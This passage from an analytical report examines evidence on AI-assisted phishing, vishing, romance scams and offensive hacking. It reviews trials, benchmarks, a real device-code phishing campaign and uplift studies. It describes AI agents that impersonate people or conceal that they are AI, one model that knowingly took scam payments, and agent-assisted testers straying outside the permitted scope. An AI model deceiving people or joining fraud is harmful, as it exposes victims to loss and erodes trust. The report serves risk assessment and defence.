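The assumed rates affect the result more than the choice between the two trials does. The trials differ by a factor of about five, while better filtering alone can reduce the result more than thirtyfold.

Phishing filters vary widely in how much they catch. The German university's filter caught practically nothing. But when Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious emails were, it flagged about 97% of the phishing messages, including all 51 AI-written ones from their trial. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of those 51. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 18.5%. A company would soon switch off a filter that blocked even one real email in twenty. Commercial filters also use evidence other than the text. Microsoft's *AI vs AI detecting an AI obfuscated phishing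 campaign* (2025) describes an AI-assisted campaign that a Microsoft product blocked by analysing the sender's infrastructure and behaviour as well as the message.

The password rate is even less certain. The 2.35% in the last row is the median share of website visitors who become customers in ordinary marketing. Heiding and colleagues used it, with a range of 0.6% to 7.9%, to estimate how many clicks earn a phisher money. An attacker would need about 2,800 targets at the high rate, or 46,000 at the low rate, to recover the cost of building the system. Their headline estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable also depends on these marketing rates.

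An attacker may need only one account to get into a company. If all 300 Tarn Valley employees receive a message and 10% click, the attacker would gain three accounts on average under the assumptions in the second row. The chance of gaining at least one would be about 95%, or about 30% with the password rate from the last row. Both probabilities leave out the effect of early reports and assume that employees respond independently.

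### AI phishing campaigns in the wild

Reports of real campaigns give the number of victims but seldom the number of people who received a message. The best-documented case of 2026 is EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals rent by subscription. *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing*, by the security company Huntress, counts 344 victim organisations in a single wave, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft 365 Under Siege* (2026) places them in five countries. Huntress linked the activity to a fairly small group using about a dozen internet addresses, according to CyberScoop's *An AI-powered phishing campaign has compromised hundreds of organizations*. The company thought it had probably found only a fraction of the victims.

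The attackers started a login and persuaded people to approve it on Microsoft's real website. This technique, called device-code phishing, doesn't require anyone to type a password into a fake page, and it can succeed even when an account requires a second login step. The password assumption in the worked example would not apply to it.

Huntress found no two identical messages across hundreds of incidents. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) presents this as a sign that the attackers used AI to personalise them, which is plausible, though ordinary software can also vary a template. Microsoft reports that the attackers used generative AI to write emails suited to each victim's role, then used automated tools to find people in finance or management among the compromised accounts. They searched some of those people's email for invoices and payment details.

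This campaign covered target research, a pretext, contact, account access and follow-up, which is more than any of the trials covered. But it is poor evidence of how much the AI-written messages contributed. Microsoft attributes the campaign's higher success rate to automation, particularly of the login step, and gives no rate for similar attacks with human-written messages. Huntress also reports that device-code phishing rose by 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026, but that figure includes attacks made without AI. Both companies sell protection against such attacks.

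Microsoft recommends that companies block device-code logins wherever they don't need them. If Tarn Valley blocked them, this version of the attack would fail even if the clerk believed the email.

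## Live conversation: phone calls and long-running deception

The email trials did not test live conversation. On a phone call, an attacker has to answer questions quickly, without the time to check each answer that email allows. They also have to avoid contradicting anything they said earlier, notice when Tarn Valley's payroll clerk becomes suspicious, and judge when to ask for the password.

### Calls to a company secretary

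*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI system could carry out vishing, or phishing by phone call. The system, ViKing, used GPT-4 Turbo to decide what to say and commercial services to convert speech to text and back. The operator gave it a phone number, the victim's name, a goal and a character to play, so the system did not research its target or choose its pretext.

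The researchers recruited 240 people online to play the secretary of a fictitious company and gave them invented company information, some of it confidential. Each participant took three calls from ViKing in random order. Two of the callers were harmless, such as a courier asking for the company's address. The other posed as the head of a partner company to get the chief executive's direct number, as IT support to get the secretary's password, or as human resources to get the secretary's social security number. The participants did not know that the callers were automated or that one of them was hostile.

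The researchers divided the 240 participants into four groups and warned each group more strongly than the last. In total, 124 participants (52%) gave away the protected information.

| Instructions before the calls | Gave away the information |
|---|---|
| Play a secretary and be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 23 of 60 (38%) |
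| The company has already suffered attacks by phone | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Figueiredo and colleagues report the first and last figures, and the two in between follow from their count of failed calls. The strongest warning more than halved the success rate, but a third of the people who heard it still disclosed the information. ViKing got the chief executive's number more often (49 of 80 people, or 61%) than the password (35 of 80, or 44%), partly because people tended to pause while spelling out the password and ViKing interrupted them.

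These rates are probably higher than a caller would achieve at Tarn Valley, because the participants were giving away invented data and had accepted the role of helping callers. But the technology was clumsy by current standards. Participants complained of slow replies and of being cut off, and in one call the bot introduced itself with the participant's name.

When the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had noticed immediately or after a few exchanges. Hindsight may have inflated that figure. If it is accurate, 197 of the 240 participants noticed the AI and 124 gave away the information, so at least 81 did both. Many people are used to automated calls from legitimate companies, so sounding like a machine does not necessarily make a caller seem dishonest.

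The failed calls show where conversation depends on the other stages of an attack. When one participant asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name, ViKing invented one, and the participant ended the call. An attacker who had researched the company would have known the name. In 48 of the 116 failed attempts, participants offered to pass the caller to a colleague or suggested sending an email, and ViKing hung up. A persistent fraudster might have followed up, although the colleague might have exposed the fraud.

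An attack call cost about $0.39, so calling all 300 Tarn Valley employees would cost about $117. The experiment had no human callers, so it can't show whether ViKing was better or worse than an experienced fraudster.

### A week of text messages

Some frauds depend on a relationship that lasts for weeks, much longer than a phone call. In romance-baiting scams, fraudsters befriend or court someone by text message, then steer them towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside these operations, most of them trafficking survivors.

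In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff worked on first contact and trust-building, which are mostly scripted text conversations. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, for example to translate messages or draft replies. But workers still copied the text across by hand, and none of the insiders described a scam that AI agents ran from start to finish. They said trafficked labour was cheaper than paying for the models. That comparison dates from 2025 at the latest, and falling prices may have changed it. The syndicates also left the final stage, taking the money, to their most skilled staff.

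To compare AI with human operators, Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners every day for a week. One partner was a university employee with six hours' training, and the other was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers believed both were human. The agent's scaffold delayed its replies, summarised earlier days so the agent could refer back to them, and restarted conversations that had gone quiet.

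The 22 people who finished the week trusted the AI partner more than the human partner (p = 0.007 for the overall score). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, while the difference in perceived reliability could have been due to chance. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI partner persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partner persuaded 18%.

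In a group of 22, those percentages correspond to about ten people complying with the AI and four with the human. The 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 24% to 68% for the AI and 5% to 40% for the human. Because each volunteer had both partners, the strength of the evidence also depends on how many people complied with both requests. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and 18% of the time if none of them did.

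The comparison has other weaknesses. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some volunteers may simply have preferred one kind of app. The human partners took part as one of their normal work duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers, by contrast, have months of practice and often work under threat of violence. The study also required volunteers to talk with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, which a scammer cannot require of a target, and 10 of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew because of the time commitment or a lack of interest.

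The study is better evidence that an AI agent can maintain a false identity for a week. The agent sometimes made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself a second time, but the volunteers accepted its excuses. A few wondered whether it was an AI, and nearly all of those decided it was human. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified which one. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so they had probably noticed some difference between the partners without treating it as a warning.

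Software that looks for harmful messages may also miss this kind of deception. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations. The tools flagged some of them, but only because of innocent messages. In the early stages of such a scam, each message is friendly and contains nothing to block.

### Persuasion without a false identity

Much larger experiments show that AI can persuade people when it argues openly for something. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers hold text conversations with people about Save the Children. Afterwards, each person could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, just over three times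 the canvassers' 6.6 pence. The experiment had 2,888 participants, so its result is much less likely to be due to chance than that of the romance-scam study.

An advocate for a real charity can answer most questions truthfully, so further questions tend to help them. Someone posing as an IT technician has to invent answers, such as a manager's name, and the clerk can check each one, so further questions tend to raise the risk of being caught. The donors also risked at most £1 and broke no rule by agreeing, whereas a clerk who reveals a password could cause serious harm and lose their job.

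The AI's threefold advantage over canvassers probably doesn't carry over to impersonation, because an agent posing as a colleague has to write at roughly human length and speed to be believable. The romance-scam agent, for example, aimed for 10 to 30 words per message. In earlier experiments on political attitudes, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while elite competitive debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An impostor that could match elite debaters would still be highly persuasive.

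One finding that does apply to deception is that people in these experiments were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with people's feeling that the partner had lied (r = 0.05).

The researchers could no longer detect the effect on donations when they offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later. This matters much less to a fraudster who needs one payment or password than to a charity looking for regular donors.

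### Asking whether the caller is an AI

A clerk who suspects that a caller is an AI could ask. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from AISI, measures how people ask and how models respond. AISI gave 784 people from 49 countries ambiguous conversations and asked what they would say to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% of their responses were direct questions. Others included questions about the other party's life and requests for a video call. Direct questions were least common in scenarios involving deception. In the dating scenarios, people may have worried about offending a genuine match.

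AISI then put the direct questions to models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The 17 text models said they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases, and the six speech models in 10% to 57%. The wording of the question affected the result more than the choice of model did. A single instruction not to disclose being AI reduced the rate to between 3% and 27%, even among the models that had disclosed it most often. Gressel and colleagues found the same weakness when they asked three models five direct questions, 20 times each. Under the romance-scam agent's instructions, no model said it was an AI.

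A model's honesty about being an AI offers little protection against an attacker, because the attacker writes the model's instructions. It is more useful when an ordinary company has not told its customer service agent whether to say it is an AI.

The Tarn Valley clerk also needs to know whether the caller really works in the IT department. Asking whether the caller is an AI wouldn't settle that, because a human impostor would truthfully say no. Hanging up and calling the IT department on its usual number would expose either kind of impostor.

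### How far simulated victims can stand in for people

Researchers can test longer and riskier scams if an AI model plays the victim. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play a seller who offers free garden furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance. The same model also played the buyer, in four versions ranging from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), and model fees came to about 2.5 cents per payment.

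The test is a good measure of whether a model will go along with a scam when its instructions call for one. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 usually kept to the role but agreed that the buyer could wait until delivery to pay. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised the scam in 105 conversations and took the money in 65 of them. In one, its reasoning included the phrase "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture. A refusal rate alone would not have shown the difference between Opus and Sonnet, because Sonnet never refused and Opus refused only three times.

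The payment rate is much weaker evidence about human buyers. When the seller went along with the scam, the three less suspicious buyers paid in 87% to 92% of conversations and the guarded buyer in 21%. But Squire had specified in the instructions what each buyer required before paying. The guarded buyer wanted signs of an identifiable person, such as a phone number. Kimi K3 invented a number in 16 of these conversations and received payment in all 16. Human buyers could have called the number, but the instructions limited both sides to the chat.

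*A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) influences its simulated results more directly by giving each simulated victim a target outcome, which guides the conversation but doesn't guarantee how it ends. That is reasonable for producing examples to train a scam detector, but a success rate calculated from those conversations would partly reflect the outcomes the researchers chose.

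*When LLMs Team Up* (2026) describes a team of agents that tried to extract three secrets from a simulated executive over ten rounds. The executive detected every attempt in the first three rounds. In the fifth round, the team obtained all three secrets undetected, while a single agent obtained one. The team may have learned from its failures, but a human executive who had caught the attackers three times would probably have warned colleagues by then.

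Studies of ordinary customer service suggest how misleading simulated people can be. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulators. The simulators created an "easy mode" in which agents succeeded more often than they did with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with their simulated customers overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones, so researchers can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount.

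Neither study involved fraud. A customer wants the agent to succeed, but the target of a scam has reason to resist, so the error could be larger or in the opposite direction. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) also notes that role-play between models leaves out many human emotional reactions and anything people do outside the conversation. For example, the clerk might panic and comply, or ask a colleague at the next desk whether the caller is genuine.

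Simulated victims are still useful for comparing models under identical conditions and checking whether an agent's story stays consistent over a long conversation, but results from them don't reliably show how many Tarn Valley employees would comply with an attacker's request.

### The search for a test of the whole chain

A test of the whole social-engineering chain would have one agent carry out every stage, from research to follow-up, against the same person, with each stage depending on what the agent had learned earlier. No such test on human subjects appears to have been published as of early December 2026.

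In the nearest published experiment, a person did the talking. *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering* (Bi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compiled a profile of the target from public information and suggested what to say during a face-to-face conversation. The 60 participants took turns as attacker and target, and the attackers received the suggestions through augmented-reality glasses. After these staged conversations, 85% of the targets were willing to accept a call from the attacker, but this figure does not show whether a call would have obtained anything.

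| Test | Who researched the target | Who held the conversation | What followed | Who was on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViKing | Nobody, the operator supplied a name | AI, by phone | Nothing | 240 people playing a secretary |
| Romance-scam study | Nobody | AI, by text for a week | A request to install an app | 22 volunteers |
| Augmented-reality study | AI | A person with AI suggestions | Willingness to take a call | 60 volunteers |
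| Marketplace scam | Nobody | AI, by text | Nothing | AI models |

Other cases come close in a different way. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) describes an agent that talked to real forum users, without revealing that it was automated, to gather information about cyber threats. It did not impersonate any real person, and it ended the conversation if someone suspected it, whereas a fraudster would try to regain their trust. Heiding and Lermen call their study of older volunteers "end-to-end", but the part with human subjects used only emails. Mythos 5's attempt to deceive a software maintainer ran from target research to follow-up, but it was accidental and failed.

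AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* lists deception that involves live interaction with a victim among the institute's concerns. In 2026, AISI presented a framework for measuring how text models can assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. The framework does not measure whether an agent can carry out every step of the crime alone.

Ethical limits explain much of the gap. Figueiredo and colleagues used invented data so that nobody could lose a real password. Gressel and colleagues banned links and calls, and they stopped after a week to limit emotional attachment. The email trials included research on real individuals, but they ended once a recipient clicked the link.

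Multiplying the separate results doesn't reliably show how often a combined attack would succeed. Suppose that 54% of a company's staff would click on a researched email and 52% would give information to a caller, the rates from the first email trial and from ViKing. If the two were independent, 28% would do both. But the share could be anywhere from 6%, if mostly different people fell for each, to 52%, if the same people fell for both. The true share could also lie outside that range, because the rates come from different groups of people, and an employee who has just clicked on a strange link may be more careful when the phone rings.

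## Uplift studies: how much a model helps a human attacker

In the phone-call and romance-scam experiments, AI systems did the talking themselves. Many attackers instead run the attack themselves and use a model for help. Uplift studies measure how much it helps. Uplift is the difference in success between people who have the model and similar people who don't. If 35% of people with a model can reach Tarn Valley's database and 20% of people without it can, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

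Researchers use the word "uplift" in different senses. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the American research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, AISI counts only what could help bad actors do real harm, and OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model version to the next. A model can show uplift in OpenAI's sense without helping its users perform any better.

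A small gain in percentage points can also be a large relative gain. If a model raises an attacker's chance of success against each company from 1% to 3%, the uplift is only two percentage points, but an attacker who targets a thousand companies can expect 30 victims instead of 10.

### Choosing the comparison and the participants

Uplift depends on what the people without the model can use instead. The table uses invented success rates, and in every row 35% of the people with the new model succeed. The last column gives the group size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

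| What the control group has | Success in the control group | Uplift | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 5% | 30 points | 24 |
| Web search | 20% | 15 points | 135 |
| Last year's model | 30% | 5 points | 1,370 |

A model looks most useful when the control group has no tools, but criminals already have search engines, so a control group with web search better shows what AI adds to resources that everyone has. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to compare it with the models already available, and that comparison requires by far the largest trial.

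Keeping AI out of the control group is also hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that search engines increasingly include AI and that participants may use commercial models after hours. If a fifth of the control group secretly used the model, a true uplift of 15 points would appear as 12, and the trial would need about 220 people per group instead of 135 to detect it.

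Few professionals now work without AI. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience and found that 159 had used language-model tools for that work in the previous year. The researchers recruited partly through online security communities, so the true share may be lower.

Uplift studies with novices can show whether a model enables new attackers, and studies with experts can show whether it makes existing attackers more effective. The tasks have to match the participants' skill. If almost everyone fails with or without the model, or if the task is so easy that all the experts succeed, the trial will find no uplift, however good the model's advice was.

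### How many people a trial needs

Let p₁ be the success rate with the model, p₀ the rate without it, and n the number of people in each group. The approximate 95% interval for the uplift is

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n]

With 31 people per group and success rates of 35% and 20%, the estimated uplift is 15 percentage points, plus or minus 22. The true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 37, so the result is consistent with both a substantial gain and none. If the true uplift were 15 points, a trial of this size would detect it only about 27% of the time.

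For an 80% chance of detecting it, the number of people per group is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / (p₁ − p₀)²

which comes to about 135. Halving the uplift would require roughly four times as many people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05, which would raise the 135 to about 230.

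*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from a pilot study that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because regulators and designers don't need a single yes-or-no answer. It recommends describing how AI changes what people do. A small study can provide such descriptions, and they can explain why a model helped or failed to help. But a small study can't support a claim that a model gives little uplift unless it reports an interval for the size of the uplift.

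### Meta's trial in 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) tested Llama 3 405B with 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the others had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty using Llama 3 as a chatbot.

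With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge even with the model.

Because the same people did both challenges, the calculation for two separate groups of 31 does not apply directly. Comparing each person's two results removes some of the variation between individuals. If the correlation between people's two results were 0.5, the interval in the worked example would narrow from 22 points either way to about 16, but it would still include zero.

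The bigger weakness is that every participant used the model in the second challenge. They may have learned from the first challenge, which would make the model look better, or run short of time in the second, which would make it look worse. Wan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and that they could detect only large effects. Their description of the uplift as "negligible" is therefore too strong for novices, although the trial is reasonable evidence that Llama 3 did not turn them into competent attackers. In 85 autonomous runs against a Windows machine, Llama 3 never successfully exploited a flaw.

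### RAND's trial with 157 people

AISI commissioned RAND to run a larger trial between September 2025 and January 2026, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Half of the 157 participants had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. The participants were novices or people with technical skills, and they attempted three attack chains of different difficulty.

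Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. The uplift estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

The gap between the 18-point and 5-point uplifts is weak evidence that novices benefit more. If half of the participants were novices, with about 39 in each group, and their completion rate rose from 20% to 38%, the interval for the 18-point uplift would be about 20 points either way. The interval for the 13-point gap would be closer to 30 points either way, because it combines the uncertainty of both uplifts.

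Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the model seemed to give people enough basic knowledge or motivation to start, but not to help them equally at every later step. A novice attacking Tarn Valley might therefore learn from a chatbot how to scan the ordering website but get stuck soon after.

Among those who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences were not significant either. If AI allowed some weaker participants to finish slowly instead of failing, the comparison would understate how much time it saved the others.

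Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those, or about one in five of the whole AI group, needed three or more follow-ups. Having to persist probably reduced the measured uplift. The trial tested models with their safeguards on, as most customers use them, so it could not show how much the same models would help without safeguards.

A biology trial had a similar problem with difficult tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found that 5.2% of novices with a language model completed a laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. With 153 participants in two roughly equal groups, the interval for the uplift runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points. A large absolute gain is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't rule out that the model nearly doubles the success rate.

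*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the transcripts, found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice and that model advice had become more accurate by 2026. The absence of uplift in 2025 was therefore partly due to the particular models tested. RAND's cyber trial also used models from 2025, and newer ones might provide more uplift even when used only as chatbots.

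### Penetration testers with a coding agent

Yu and colleagues found a much larger uplift in a trial with 40 penetration testers. They paired participants with similar experience, then randomly chose one person in each pair to use Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in an identical simulated network.

| Result | With the agent | Without it |
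|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 (65%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The score weights each valid finding by its severity. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had a higher score and more findings. But the highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI.

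Among testers with the agent, 65% obtained findings on internal machines, compared with 15% of those without it. This is the most relevant result for a complete attack. All 40 testers had gained a foothold in the outer part of the network, so the agent helped mainly after entry. The uplift was 50 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 24 to 76. An effect this large can be detected with only 20 people per group, although its size remains uncertain.

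The same model and agent also attempted the task without a human. The agent made 22 findings and scored 76, above the average for either group of testers, but never got into the internal network. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together can do what neither easily does alone. That is plausible because the testers intervened 1,131 times, most often to tell the agent what to do next. Nearly a third of the interventions came while they were extending an attack beyond the first machine. But the paper reports only one autonomous run, and an agent that got inside half the time would have a 50% chance of failing a single run.

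This trial and RAND's differ in too many ways to tell why their results differed. Yu and colleagues gave experienced testers an agent that could operate the tools itself, while most of RAND's participants were less skilled and had chatbots. The models were also about a year apart.

Competition results are easier to collect than trial results but harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams in a 72-hour contest. The contest did not assign AI at random, so the teams with agents may already have been more skilled or better prepared. Its organiser, Hack The Box, presented the data to employers in a report called *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, whose title implies that AI caused the difference.

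### AISI's fraud and cybercrime framework

These trials covered hacking, so they give little evidence of how much a model helps someone deceive Tarn Valley's payroll clerk. At AISI, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of help in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They asked 14 models for help with romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to get money or information from employees.

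With advice from law enforcement, they divided each crime into six stages:

1. planning and preparation
2. gathering information about the target
3. creating false identities or documents
4. contacting and deceiving the target
5. avoiding detection
6. reaching more victims

For each stage, the researchers wrote an initial request and a follow-up, so each conversation had 12 requests. The supposed criminal was a non-technical individual, a technical individual or an organised group. In one version of each conversation, the user stated a criminal purpose, and in the other, presented the requests as legitimate. Running the conversations with different model settings produced 20,088 graded responses.

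GPT-4.1 graded each response on two six-point scales. Actionability measures whether someone could use the response directly in a crime. Information access measures whether the response provides more than a person would easily find through a web search. The shares for a score of 3 are derived from the published figures for the other rows.

| Score | Actionability | Share | Information access | Share |
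|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic information | 88.5% | Refusal or basic search results | 67.5% |
| 3 | Customised draft that needs more work | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready-to-use material, or a tool that carries out tasks | 5.6% | Detailed guidance, or hard-to-find insights | 7.5% |

Two of the models were "uncensored" (retrained to remove their safeguards), and 22.5% of their responses scored 4 or above on actionability. The choice of model affected actionability most, followed by whether the user admitted the criminal purpose. The user's supposed technical skill made little difference. On average, the models gave the most assistance with executive impersonation, though its scores were still low.

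### Does the framework show "relatively minimal uplift"?

Mai and colleagues conclude that current text models provide "relatively minimal uplift" for these crimes unless the user makes an extensive effort to bypass the safeguards. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that models from 2025 mostly gave little usable help in response to a fixed set of requests.

Nobody in the study attempted a fraud with or without a model, so it did not measure uplift as a difference in success. Nobody carried out the web searches used for comparison either, so experts judged what people could have found. By their judgement, about a third of responses scored 3 or above on information access, which means they were at least better organised than manual research. Whether this counts as minimal depends on how much that organisation helps a criminal, which the study could not measure.

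The overall percentages also depend on which models the researchers included. The paper lists 30 configurations of the 14 models, 17 of them versions of Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest predicted actionability of any model when the purpose appeared legitimate. A fraudster would not choose models in these proportions and could keep using the most helpful one.

A model that refuses gets a low score of 1 whether or not it could have helped, so the scores of well-guarded models reveal little about their skill. The two uncensored models refused less, but they were small (an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model). No model in the study was both highly capable and uncensored. Newer and larger models did not give more help, but this may be only because their safeguards worked.

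AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* states that the high-scoring responses came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The paper's figures are hard to reconcile with this. If each configuration answered the same number of requests, the two uncensored models produced about 7% of all responses and only about a quarter of those that scored 4 or above on actionability. The rest came from models that the paper does not classify as uncensored, though some of these may be open-weight models that AISI considers weakly guarded.

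Other features of the design probably lowered the scores. The follow-up requests stayed the same whatever the model answered, while a real user would ask for corrections or try another model. The models produced only text, although many frauds now use AI-generated voices, images or video. Because nobody contacted a victim, the study could not show whether a "ready-to-use" message would have worked or whether a rough draft would have been good enough. In the earlier email trials, click rates for AI-written messages varied widely.

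The automatic grader was a lesser problem. Its agreement with human experts on actionability was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 between the experts themselves. The grader could have misscored individual responses, but this is unlikely to explain why 88.5% of responses scored so low.

Mai and colleagues write that scores of 5 and 6 were rare because they required "autonomous task execution beyond current model capabilities". The test was poorly suited to establish this, because the models answered questions in a chat and had no tools for contacting anyone or controlling a computer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the 14 models tested, was also the main model behind the romance-scam agent that kept up a false identity with volunteers for a week. So with a suitable scaffold, a model from the study could carry out much of the fourth stage by itself.

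For intrusions, the remark is now clearly out of date. Zorz reports that two OpenAI models have since compromised AISI's Zero Energy range autonomously. This does not show that a model can complete a whole fraud against a person, which remains untested, but it is no longer safe to assume by default that such a fraud is "beyond current model capabilities".

### Why weak advice and strong agents are compatible

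The most direct comparison comes from RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which gave the challenges from the human trial to Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and model fees for all of them totaled less than $20. In the earlier trial, people with chatbots had up to eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

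Part of the difference comes from newer models, and part from removing the human from each step. Someone who uses a model as an adviser has to describe the situation accurately, understand the answer and carry it out without mistakes. An agent receives the result of its last action, corrects any error and tries again.

Suppose an attack has ten steps and the model, acting alone, completes each one 95% of the time. Suppose also that a novice using it as an adviser describes the problem correctly 80% of the time and carries out the advice correctly 85% of the time. The novice then completes each step about 65% of the time (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.85).

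| Who acts | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 60% | 0.6% |
| Novice advised by the model | 65% | 1.3% |
| Model alone | 95% | 60% |

In this invented example, advice adds only 0.7 points, and a trial would need about 3,300 people per group to detect that difference reliably. But the same model finishes 60% of attacks when it acts as an agent, so a low uplift from advice is not evidence that a model would perform poorly as an agent.

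A live hacking competition produced evidence of this bottleneck. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants who could use an AI assistant and found that poor prompts and missing context often held them back more than the model's reasoning did. Novices often repeated a request in the hope of a better answer. The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best of 12 configurations earned 4,900 of 7,700 points for about $96, enough for second place among the human teams. Picking the best of 12 afterwards overstates the agents' performance, but the study found that the more advanced agents generally beat most human teams.

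However, people can also improve an agent's results. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the testers got into the internal network more often than the single autonomous run would suggest the agent could alone. They had penetration-testing experience and could redirect the agent when it got stuck, whereas a novice might approve whatever it proposed. A stronger model also leaves less for a person to correct, as the runs on Zero Energy showed.

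When an agent does nearly all the work, uplift depends mainly on what the user could have done without it. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time whoever starts it, a novice who would otherwise succeed 1% of the time gains 59 percentage points, and an expert who would otherwise succeed 50% of the time gains 10. Agents could therefore greatly widen the gap in uplift between novices and technical users, for which RAND's trial found only weak evidence.

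Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve the harder challenges. Their instructions to the agent required no knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only when a process stopped responding. But the researchers ran the agent themselves, and a novice might have had trouble installing it or recognising that it was stuck. In one case, a model had an easier task because it used another model's earlier progress on the target. The challenges also had no active defenders.

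A randomised trial that gave some novices an agent, others a chatbot and the rest only web search would test that conclusion properly. Until then, the nearest evidence comes from actual crimes. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an inexperienced attacker who breached 14 companies while AI agents did most of the work. This case has no control group, and the attacker might have breached some of those companies with ordinary hacking tools. But it shows that a person without much skill can use agents to get into real companies, which none of the chatbot trials could show.

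## From results to thresholds: cost, bottlenecks and developers' rules

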